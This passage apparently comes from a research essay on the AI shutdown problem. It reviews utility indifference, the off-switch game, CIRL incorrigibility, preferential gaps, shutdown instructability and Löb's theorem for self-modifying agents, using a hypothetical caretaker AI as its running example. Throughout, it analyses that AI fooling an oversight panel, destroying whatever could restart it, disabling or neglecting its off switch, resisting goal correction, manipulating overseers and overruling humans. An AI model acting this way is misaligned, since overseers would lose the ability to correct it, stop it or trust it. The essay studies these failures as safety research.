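The third assumption fails if the AI does not pursue the goal as intended. Training might produce an AI that seemed to have the right goal in tests but behaved differently elsewhere. Its earlier training might also interfere. In Conitzer's example, an AI that has learned to complete every objective it receives might postpone its shutdown until it has done the secondary task as well as possible, and make major changes to the world in the process.

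The last assumption concerns how people will respond when an expensive AI switches itself off. Its owners may simply make the switch harder to reach and restart the AI. Conitzer fears that developers would do this repeatedly, competing over who would take the larger risk, until an AI did something dangerous without shutting itself down. He therefore recommends adding the shutdown goal to other safety methods. It might help even if the designers had overlooked a dangerous ability, because the AI might first develop another ability that let it reach the switch.

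Conitzer also worries about an AI that helps similar AIs to shut down before it shuts itself down. Evidential and functional decision theory, two accounts of rational choice, may recommend this even to an AI that cares only about its own shutdown. Helping the others is good evidence that AIs that reason the same way will help it too. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so it gives the AI no such reason. Conitzer suggests that the goal could be to shut down without help from other AIs, which he says might be enough.

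Offering shutdown as a reward may also fail for a decision-theoretic reason. *Mr Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* independently proposes much the same design, named after a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to cease to exist. In the comments, a critic argues that the AI might refuse to work. People would not bother to create an AI that they expected to refuse, so an AI that would rather not exist has a reason to be the kind that refuses. The proposal's author replies that the AI would also want to do the task for its own sake, only less than it wanted to shut down.

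The critic answers that designers who could control an AI's goals this precisely could give it the task directly. This is a serious problem for the whole approach. The author thinks shutdown has a much simpler core than other safe goals, which is plausible. But the AI also has to shut down without copying itself or destroying anything, and the designers would need similar restrictions if they gave it the task directly. Another commenter objects on moral grounds to creating a mind that wishes not to exist, because its life might resemble constant extreme suffering.

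### A guard that wants to leave

Suppose the governments in the opening example install a shutdown-seeking caretaker. It loses one point for every year it runs, and the governments promise to switch it off once a panel accepts a solution to alignment. The caretaker expects that finding a sound solution would take 20 years, so it would lose 20 points. In eight years, it could produce a flawed solution that would fool the panel, and it would lose only eight points. It would choose the flawed solution because nothing that happens after its shutdown affects its score.

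Offering the caretaker shutdown as a reward therefore encourages it to produce whatever passes the check. The checking program in *Self-shutdown AI* can test whether proposed proteins have the right shape, but nobody has a comparable program for alignment. However good a human panel could be, the caretaker would have every reason to look for its weaknesses.

The caretaker might also find a quicker way to get itself shut down than deceiving the panel. If it let a dangerous project get through, the governments might decide within a year that it was useless and switch it off, and it would lose only one point. They could refuse to switch it off for failing, but that would leave a bad guard in charge. The slow shutdown that Goldstein and Robinson recommend would also be a poor punishment here, because a caretaker with hardly any computing power could not guard anything.

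A caretaker AI that seeks shutdown might get itself shut down before the world is safe, whereas an ordinary one might keep control too long. To be better at protecting the world, the shutdown-seeking AI would need a strong goal of doing so, which would again give it a reason to keep control.

The design also conflicts with the power a caretaker needs. It is supposed to make an AI shut itself down when it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and an AI that could find and block every dangerous project on Earth would already be that capable. If the design worked, the caretaker would shut itself down almost immediately. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable AI might do this, and say people should then be relieved that shutdown was its only goal. The designers could try to keep the caretaker from reaching its off switch, but the barrier would have to hold against an AI with worldwide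 powers and a strong motive to break it.

A barrier that held for years might still fail. Conitzer imagines an AI that fails to reach its switch for a long time and helps people with so many things that they come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then it finds a way to shut itself down. If it was the caretaker, nothing would be left to block dangerous projects. He recommends exits that an AI either finds right away or never finds. He adds that people might not be able to fall back on an older, weaker AI. If the newer AI had learned how to get out from a widely publicised discovery, the older one might be able to use it too.

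The design makes more sense for an AI that works on alignment in a laboratory and does not protect anything. If it shut down too early, the researchers would lose some work but could try again. People would not need to keep it running, but they would still have to check its solution.

### Destroying whatever could restart it

People can switch an AI back on after shutting it down. The governments would have a strong reason to restart the caretaker if dangerous projects resumed after its shutdown.

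Suppose the caretaker could shut down today, but expects a 50 per cent chance that people would later restart it and run it for another 30 years. If it still loses one point for each year it runs, including years after a restart, it would lose 15 points on average by shutting down today. It would do better to stay on for a few years and use them to make a restart impossible. It might begin by deleting its backups, but people could build it again, so it would also have a reason to destroy the computing centres or kill the people who knew how.

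A comment on *Self-shutdown AI* compares an AI with the goal of being shut down to a "useless box", a toy that switches itself off whenever someone switches it on. The intelligent version would destroy itself and anything that could re-create it. A commenter on *Mr Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* suggests that the AI's best strategy might be to build a successor that killed everyone and then shut itself down.

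Goldstein and Robinson distinguish between AIs that seek temporary shutdown and AIs that seek permanent shutdown. An AI that wanted to shut down temporarily might first set up defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it was off. They think an AI seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. But for that AI, any restart would be a failure. They also warn that an AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none of them ever ran again.

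The designers could try to give the AI the goal of ending its present run, with no concern for later ones. In the example, the AI would then shut down today, because a restart would not matter to it. The theorems about negative rewards do not settle whether a real AI would reason this way, because they assume that death is permanent. The designers would also have to define a "run" for an AI that operates as thousands of copies at once, and train the AI to accept their definition.

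People might not be able to correct the shutdown goal later if they got it wrong. Goldstein and Robinson admit that the AI may resist attempts to remove the goal, because without it the AI would be less likely to shut down.

They are more optimistic about any further AIs that it builds. An AI with a badly chosen goal would be as unpredictable to an AI maker as to a human one, so they expect a shutdown-seeking AI to give its helpers the goal of shutting down too. That is a good reason to be careful with a helper that might interfere with its maker's shutdown. But once the maker has shut down for good, nothing the helper does next affects the maker's goal unless it leads to a restart. And if the maker built the helper to prevent a restart, it would need the helper to keep running.

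## Can an AI be made indifferent to being stopped, or willing to defer?

A caretaker that wanted to be shut down might give up control too early, and one with almost any other goal might never give it up. Some researchers have therefore tried to design an AI that does its work without caring whether people stop it. Others want an AI that lets people stop it because they may know something it does not. Most of this research uses small mathematical models, in which researchers can prove what an agent would do.

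### Compensating the AI for being stopped

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This offers little protection, because a superintelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

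Soares and colleagues examined the idea in a model with three steps. The agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent a press.
- It has no reason to cause one.
- It has a reason to build other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
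- Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

"Corrigibility" rejects the simpler method of penalizing an agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button. An agent that still had a reason to deceive its programmers would look for ways to mislead them that did not fit the definition of deception. The paper compares adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

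Their design, which follows Armstrong's, combines two utility functions. *U*ₙ scores the agent's normal work, and *U*ₛ rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it receives *U*ₛ plus a correction *f*, which depends on the agent's first action, *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

E stands for the average value the agent expects, given what follows the vertical bar. Suppose normal work is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 5. The correction is then 95, and the agent gets 100 whether or not anybody presses the button. If it put in effort that used up one point, either to guard the button or to get somebody to press it, it would get 99 either way, so it does neither.

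Once somebody has pressed the button, nothing the agent does can change the correction. The agent can then raise its score only by doing well on *U*ₛ, so it shuts down. The correction also has to be updated as the agent's prospects change. With a fixed bonus of 95, an agent that won the lottery and could now expect 200 from its normal work would have a reason to guard the button again.

### What the correction leaves unprotected

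This agent has no reason to keep its button working. Suppose the wire behind the button has corroded, and repairing it would cost one point of normal work. The agent expects 99 points if it repairs the wire and 100 if it does not, so it leaves the wire corroded. If it could gain a point by using the button's parts for something else, it would take the button apart.

Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not make any sacrifice, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down properly. Suppose that neglect lowers the value of shutdown from 5 to −1,000. The correction rises from 95 to 1,100, so the agent still expects a total of 100. It would be just as careless about giving any new version of itself a working shutdown button.

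An online entry on *utility indifference* describes an early version of the correction that researchers now consider flawed. It recommends being suspicious of any formula that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function. The formula above has one in front of the value of shutting down, so if the agent does anything that makes its shutdown go worse, the correction makes up the loss.

A second problem arises because the agent plans by considering only the futures in which nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5 points. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the only future without a press is the one with heads, so it expects 10. An agent that could not reach its button might instead commit to doing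 something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

The reverse case is worse for a caretaker, because people intend to stop it when there is good news. Suppose the caretaker scores 100 for a decade in which researchers find a sound solution and 60 for a decade in which they do not, and it thinks the two are equally likely. If people have promised to press the button when they find a solution, the button stays unpressed only if they don't find one, so the caretaker expects 60. If it could persuade people never to press the button, it would expect 80, the average of 100 and 60. It therefore has a reason to interfere with its own release, even though the correction was supposed to remove that reason.

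Soares and colleagues thought the agent might stop arranging presses in this way if it reasoned about what would happen if somebody pressed the button, whatever the cause. Carey and Everitt describe a similar later design called causal indifference. Such an agent does not try to influence the order to stop, but it prepares to follow such an order and avoids building helpers that would ignore it. It still has no reason to keep people properly informed, so a causally indifferent caretaker could keep its off switch working and never tell anyone that the solution was ready.

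### Deferring because people may know better

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, studies a robot that, unlike an indifferent AI, learns something useful from an order to stop. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose a caretaker is deciding whether to close a computing centre. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that closing the centre would leave people better off, which it scores as +10, and a 40 per cent chance that closing it would do serious harm, which it scores as −20.

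- If it acts at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it defers to someone who always decides correctly, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

*The Off-Switch Game* proves that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, because such a human allows an action only when it is good. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence about the action. A robot that expected people to press the switch at random would have no reason to wait for their decision.

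Real people make mistakes, and a confident robot may prefer its own judgement to theirs. Suppose the caretaker is now 99 per cent sure that closing the centre would be good, and the officials who review its proposals wrongly reject 5 per cent of good ones and wrongly approve 5 per cent of bad ones. Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Deferring is worth only about 9.4, because the officials would block many more good closures than bad ones. The caretaker therefore closes the centre without asking.

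| Caretaker's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if officials err 5% of the time | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 8.45 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.49 | 0.2% |

The last column shows how quickly the caretaker's tolerance for human error shrinks as it becomes more confident. After thirty years of monitoring the world's computing centres, it would know far more about them than the officials did, and would probably be very confident about most of its decisions. It could stop deferring to the officials even if they reasoned perfectly, because anyone who has seen only a small part of the evidence will reject some good proposals.

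Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should not always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child turn it off. But a caretaker AI that had become much more capable than its overseers might see them in roughly the same way, as too limited to be trusted with the off switch.

Designers could try to keep the AI uncertain, but this would make it less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified produced less value for the human. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a caretaker would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain has a strong reason to defer but is too inefficient to be useful.

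The model also assumes that the robot can learn what people want only from their decision about the switch. If it has other sources of information, it may do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A caretaker with a worldwide surveillance system would have many such sources.

Two papers from 2025 change the game so that the robot learns the human's preferences from the choices it observes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, a robot that keeps its off switch must be uncertain about what the human wants. A system that makes a best guess about human preferences without tracking its uncertainty may therefore disable its switch.

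*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds that people can seem less rational than they are. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't compare the two answers still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. The robot mistakes this for irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer. Officials who had to choose between two very different futures might look equally unreliable to a caretaker AI.

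### When the AI's uncertainty is the wrong kind

An AI can be uncertain about how to achieve its goal and still resist having the goal corrected. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would try to learn from its programmers whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, including programmers who realised they had given it the wrong goal.

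*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models this worry as a game with numerical payoffs. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's tastes. The AI learns about those tastes from the person's instructions. But in one game out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI counts the −50 as +54.

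The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. It treats an order to stop as evidence about the person's tastes, but more such evidence cannot correct the sign error. The AI causes the 50-point loss in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. No game can earn the person more than 2 points, so they lose on average whatever instructions they give.

Carey then changes the AI so that it must shut down when ordered. The person now gets 0.9 points on average, because the order works even when the AI's reward is wrong. But if the AI can avoid the situation where the person can give the order, it does, and the expected loss returns.

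The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* does not apply to this AI, because the theorem assumes that the robot interprets the evidence correctly. Carey objected that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. He recommended a small, simple shutdown module, separate from the rest of the AI, whose code programmers could check rigorously. The AI would need to have no reason to remove the module and some small reason to keep it, even if much else in its design was wrong. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one. Utility indifference could not give the AI a reason to keep the module, since an indifferent AI would dismantle it for spare parts.

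In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that even an AI without programming errors might not defer. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice would turn down the hotel in the 10 per cent of cases where she would dislike it. That advantage disappears if the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2 per cent. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself.

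Rob would still be glad to hear what Alice thinks, as long as he could ignore it. Neth points out that learning from people differs from deferring to them, because an AI that defers gives up the option to overrule them. A caretaker could therefore consult the public sincerely and often, and still do what it had already planned.

Neth also doubts that every AI would value the information. The usual proof that free information never hurts assumes that an agent maximises its expected score and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may prefer not to have the information, because evidence can mislead. Following the rules of probability exactly is also so demanding that real systems will probably only approximate it, and an agent that knows it might update wrongly can sometimes rationally refuse information.

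Defenders of the approach can reply that an AI *should* overrule people when it knows better. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have disagreed about whether this refusal to defer is desirable or a flaw. Neth accepts that overruling Alice looks reasonable if Rob started with sensible beliefs about what she likes. But designers made Rob uncertain because they did not know how to write down human preferences correctly, and writing down the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. If the starting beliefs are wrong, Rob overrules Alice for bad reasons and with the same confidence.

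One could also reply that an AI that defers almost every time is safe enough. Neth answers that a single exception may be irreversible, and that nobody has shown exceptions would be rare. For a caretaker, refusing to leave would matter more than any other exception, because an AI that refuses has not given up control, even if it deferred on every computing centre for thirty years.

### An agent that does not compare long lives with short ones

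Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which agents would interfere with a shutdown button, and does not assume that they maximise a utility function. He proves three theorems, each of which holds under a list of conditions. Roughly, they are:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one.
- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
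- An agent that is patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The third theorem is a problem for a caretaker AI, because a caretaker has to be very patient. One that cared only about the next few days would not work this year to keep control of a button that people might press in 2060, but it would also neglect a dangerous project ten years from completion.

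Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for a safe design, because any agent that does not interfere with its shutdown button must violate at least one of their conditions. A quick review found no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents another negative result, for agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its model, switching off earns zero reward forever, while even catastrophes earn a small positive reward because the designers failed to score them properly, so such an agent prefers a catastrophe to switching itself off.

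In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much Thornley's first theorem proves about catastrophic risk. The theorem applies only to agents that care about the results of interfering with the shutdown button and not about the interference itself, so it does not cover an AI that objects to interfering. Thorstad also distinguishes between what an agent prefers in general and what it prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to.

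The dog example shows that an agent can like what it is doing and still obey, but leaves open what a cleverer dog would do if it could see the order coming and run out of earshot. A rule against interfering would have to cover that case too. It would then have the same problem as the penalties for deception, because the AI could look for ways to avoid the order that didn't count as interference.

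Thorstad argues more generally that the argument from self-preservation depends on everything an AI values. An AI might want to finish its task but also want people to be safe and to get what they prefer. The second goal could outweigh its reason to stay switched on, especially if staying on would lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the claim that almost any AI would resist being switched off, but it doesn't remove the problem for a caretaker, which may sincerely believe that people are safer while it is in charge.

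Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between lives of different lengths. It could prefer one 30-year life to another, but it would have no preference between a 10-year life and a 30-year life. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that can survive a small improvement to one of the options. For example, someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer or a musician will probably not be swayed by an extra pound a year. If they were indifferent between the two careers, any small improvement to one would make them prefer it.

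To see how this would protect a shutdown button, suppose the caretaker expects one point for each year it runs. It thinks people are equally likely to stop it after 10 years or let it run for 30. By giving up one point, it could reduce the chance of being stopped early to 10 per cent.

| | Value if stopped after 10 years | Value if it runs for 30 years | Average for an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
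| Leave the button alone | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Interfere with the button | 9 | 29 | 27 |

An ordinary agent interferes because it expects 27 if it does and only 20 if it doesn't. An agent of the kind Thornley proposes compares lives of the same length, so it compares 9 with 10 and 29 with 30. Interfering makes both lives slightly worse, and the agent has no preference for the longer life that could make up for this. The agent would also need a rule for gambles, such as never choosing an option that is worse than another at every length.

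The same rule would let the caretaker dismantle the button if using the button's parts gained it a point. It would compare 11 with 10 for the 10-year life and 31 with 30 for the 30-year life, and prefer dismantling in both cases. Agents with preferential gaps can also trade themselves into a worse position. The caretaker might swap a 30-year life worth 31 for a 10-year life worth 10, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a 30-year life worth only 30. It could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, but the designers would have to train it to follow that policy too.

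A caretaker that did not care how long it lasted might also fail to protect itself from enemies. If a rival AI were about to destroy it, the caretaker would have no reason to spend resources on a defence that only made it last longer. The designers could try to make the gap apply only to shutdowns by the authorised button, but they would then have to teach the caretaker to tell those shutdowns from other threats. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high safety tax in reduced performance. He wants better evidence that AIs would resist shutdown before developers decide whether to accept that loss.

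### Putting the order above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues would keep the AI's preference about shutdown but make it depend on what the human has just said. The AI would prefer to shut down if the human says "shut down" and to stay on if the human says "don't shut down". They argue that this preference has to outrank every other one, so that no amount of success at the task could make up for evading the order.

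An ordinary utility function cannot make obedience always outrank the task. If disobeying loses the AI a million points but lets it finish work worth two million, it will disobey. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the AI first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. They say this solves the shutdown problem as Thornley stated it.

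Giving obedience absolute priority causes problems when nothing is certain. Suppose the caretaker can reduce the chance that a future shutdown order will fail from one in a billion to one in two billion by giving up a year of its normal work. If obedience always comes first, it should do so. Soares and colleagues had already warned against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs, because it might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The designers could limit the priority to orders that people have already given, but then the AI would again have no strong reason to keep the button working before an order is given.

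### Defining success by what the AI does

Carey and Everitt use a causal model to define shutdown instructability in terms of what an AI must do for people to be in control, whatever its motives. The AI must be *obedient*, even to an order that nobody would normally have given. It must ensure that the human is *vigilant*, asking it to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given what the human knows. It must also be *cautious*, so that shutting it down would, on average, leave the human with at least a neutral level of welfare, which the model sets at zero.

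They prove that such an AI benefits the human, meaning that it does not leave the human below that neutral level on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human orders a shutdown, and the AI obeys. If the human does not give the order, continuing must be at least as good as stopping. The human therefore always does at least as well as under an immediate shutdown, and caution ensures that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

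The definition covers unexpected orders to rule out a caretaker that has a perfect record of obedience only because it made sure that nobody ever gave an order it would refuse. Carey and Everitt call an AI *weakly* shutdown instructable if it obeys only the orders that actually arise. Officials who looked at thirty years of records could not tell such an AI from one that meets the full definition.

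Even the stronger definition allows some manipulation. In one example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue, because the cure outweighs the harm. A caretaker AI could gain influence in the same way for decades, as long as it did enough good each year that keeping it running was better than shutting it down.

The definition is also specific to a particular human and interaction. An AI that was shutdown instructable under one group of officials might not be under their successors, who might be less alert or know less about what it was doing. A caretaker could also run as many cooperating systems. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have begun to study whether AIs that would each accept human oversight alone still accept it as a group.

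When Carey and Everitt published the definition in 2023, they found that no earlier method gave an AI a reason to accept correction in every plausible toy example. They proposed their own algorithm, but it requires the AI to have workable concepts of vigilance and caution. Both are judgements about what people value, which is what designers find hardest to specify.

### When nobody gives the order

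Suppose the researchers have found a sound solution, but the officials are comfortable and don't press the shutdown button. An indifferent caretaker AI keeps working, because it plans as if nobody will press the button. A caretaker with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to give up control now rather than in twenty years. One that puts obeying a shutdown order above everything else has nothing to obey, because the officials haven't given the order.

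A caretaker that is uncertain about what people want could at least propose its own departure and let them decide. It would do so only if it thought leaving might be good for them, which depends on whether it believes the solution works. Shutdown instructability has a similar requirement, because the AI must make sure people would ask it to stop whenever stopping was better given what they knew. For a caretaker, they would have to know whether the solution is sound. None of these designs gives the caretaker a way to find that out or a reason to report its findings honestly.

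## Would the commitment survive when the AI rewrites itself?

If a caretaker AI held power for thirty years, it or its engineers would fix its code, move it to new hardware and train more capable versions. Any of these changes could accidentally remove its commitment to give up control, or the AI could use them to remove it deliberately.

### Judging the future by present goals

The usual argument that an agent will protect its goals does not hold for every agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when it does. They compared three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate a change to themselves:

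- A *realistic* agent predicts how its changed self would act, and scores the results with the utility function it has now.
- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.

In one example, a chess-playing AI finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement, and afterwards only has to stop people from restoring the old function. A realistic agent predicts that it would play worse chess after the change, so it leaves its utility function alone.

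Suppose a caretaker's current utility function gives 90 points to a future where it leaves on time and 40 to one where it stays. It could install a new function that gives every future 100 points, and the changed caretaker would then stay.

| Agent | Value of keeping the present function | Value of installing the new one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 90 | 40 | It keeps the commitment |
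| Hedonistic | 90 | 100 | It drops the commitment |
| Ignorant | 90 | 90 | It could do either |

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that every later version of a realistic agent acts as well, judged by the original utility function, as the original agent would have. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement. The 2016 proof doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

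The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it. A caretaker that misunderstood its own code could delete the commitment by mistake. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the information the agent receives. If the caretaker scored points for leaving once a database recorded a solution, it could edit the database without changing its utility function.

### A flawed commitment lasts just as long

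A realistic agent protects the utility function it has, which may not be the one its designers meant to give it. Suppose the designers reward the caretaker for leaving when a particular panel of scientists accepts a solution, but governments later replace that panel with another. The caretaker would get no reward for leaving when the new panel accepts a solution, so it has a reason to resist an update that names the new panel. It would then keep its original release condition, which nobody could ever meet.

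Everitt and colleagues accept that realistic agents resist correction in this way. They also warn that a realistic agent meant to learn what people want has a reason to stop learning if learning changes its utility function, because each change would make it pursue its present goal less well. Designers could avoid this by giving the AI a fixed goal and letting it learn what that goal involves, but the AI would then protect any mistake in the goal, such as the sign error in Carey's model.

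An AI might also remove its own habit of experimenting. Designers often make a learning agent try actions that look inferior so that it can discover whether its beliefs about the world are wrong. These experiments usually lower the agent's expected score, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop making them. A caretaker AI that did this could remain wrong for decades about whether people were ready to take over.

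Goal preservation therefore helps only if the designers get the commitment right before the AI can resist changes to it. If they want to be able to correct it later, the utility function has to favour accepting corrections, and Soares and Carey found weaknesses in the proposals for achieving that.

### Forbidding the AI to change

Goertzel's remedy was to give his AI nanny strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence. People are less likely to lose track of an AI that hardly changes. But some changes are useful, such as making the AI faster while leaving its behaviour essentially the same. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows such changes and penalises all others.

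A ban on self-modification would be especially damaging for a caretaker. Rival developers would keep improving their systems, and a caretaker that could not change might no longer be able to find or stop them after twenty years. If it could not fix security holes in its own code, someone could also use them to take it over.

The ban also needs a definition of change. An AI that learns from experience may behave very differently after thirty years even if nobody has edited its program. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification in their model. An AI that never touched its own code could also build a separate, more capable system and leave the work to it.

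A less drastic rule would let the AI change itself whenever it could prove that the change was good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system like this, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its code once it proves that doing so would raise its expected future utility. For a caretaker, designers might require a proof that the new version would be safe and would still leave on time. But if the new version reasons as well as the old one, a theorem of mathematical logic is an obstacle to that proof.

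### What Löb's theorem rules out

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building other agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. They called them *tiling* agents because the same design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. The straightforward way to build such an agent fails because of Löb's theorem.

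The theorem concerns a formal system *T*, a set of axioms and rules for proving mathematical statements. *T* has to be strong enough to express statements about its own proofs. For any statement *P*:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself.

1. Logicians can construct a sentence *S* that amounts to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P* is true".
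2. Suppose *T* proves *S*. *T* can check that proof, so it also proves "*T* proves *S*". From these two results it can derive *P*. A proof of *S* would therefore lead to a proof of *P*.
3. *T* can follow the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*".
4. By assumption, *T* also proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Joining this to step 3, it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *P* is true".
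5. That last sentence is *S*, so *T* has proved *S*. By step 2, it also proves *P*.

If *T* is free of contradictions, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it would prove in particular that if it proves "0 = 1", then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove the false statement "0 = 1", which would contradict its own arithmetic.

Suppose the first version of a caretaker takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It is considering a second version, which follows the same rule and uses the same *T* but finds proofs much faster. Before switching on the second version, the first has to prove that whatever the second does will be safe.

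1. The second version will close a certain computing centre only if it has proved in *T* that closing it is safe.
2. To approve the second version, the first needs to prove in *T* that if *T* proves the closure safe, then the closure is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only if it also proves outright that the closure is safe.
4. The same is true of every other action that the second version might take.

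The first version would therefore need a separate proof for everything its replacement might do. But a more capable replacement is worth building because it will find good actions the first version could not have worked out in advance.

The first version could approve a replacement that used a weaker system. Suppose it reasons in *T*+1, which is *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. It can then trust a replacement that reasons in *T*. That replacement cannot trust another one that uses *T*, so it would have to build something weaker still. Designers who wanted the caretaker to rewrite itself 20 times could start it with 20 extra levels of trust, but each rewrite would use one up.

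A caretaker that required this kind of proof might be unable to upgrade itself, even when the replacement was good and safe.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. A simpler idea is for the first version to check only that its replacement will act on proofs in *T* and will impose the same rule on anything it builds. It would not have to prove that those proofs lead to true conclusions. The rule would then pass from each version to the next, but no version could ever improve its system of logic, and all of them would have to trust *T* without being able to prove that trust justified. The designers would already have relied on *T* when they built the first version, so these drawbacks may be acceptable.

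The problem remains for real machines, which have limited memory and time, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners that can search only proofs of limited length.

A more promising approach is for the AI to rely on probability instead of proof. People trust colleagues without being able to verify every future decision, and an AI could similarly assign a high probability to its replacement's conclusions being correct. Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their properties when they rewrite themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results of that kind.

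By one definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A safety property such as leaving on time usually cannot persist by itself, because everything the argument for it relies on has to persist too. For example, a caretaker AI could carefully preserve the instruction to leave when there is a solution, while its idea of what counts as a solution changes over the years.

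Their results concern *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. The standard example is a coin toss arranged by a perfect predictor. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so under most decision theories it should refuse. An updateless agent still pays, because it would have wanted to commit to paying before the toss.

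A caretaker faces a similar choice. Suppose it values leaving after thirty years in office at 90, staying indefinitely at 100, and never holding office at 0. The founders will install it only if they predict that it will leave. By year 30 it is already in office, so an ordinary agent compares 90 with 100 and stays. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before the founders made their prediction. If the founders predict well, a policy of staying would have left it with 0 instead of 90, so it leaves.

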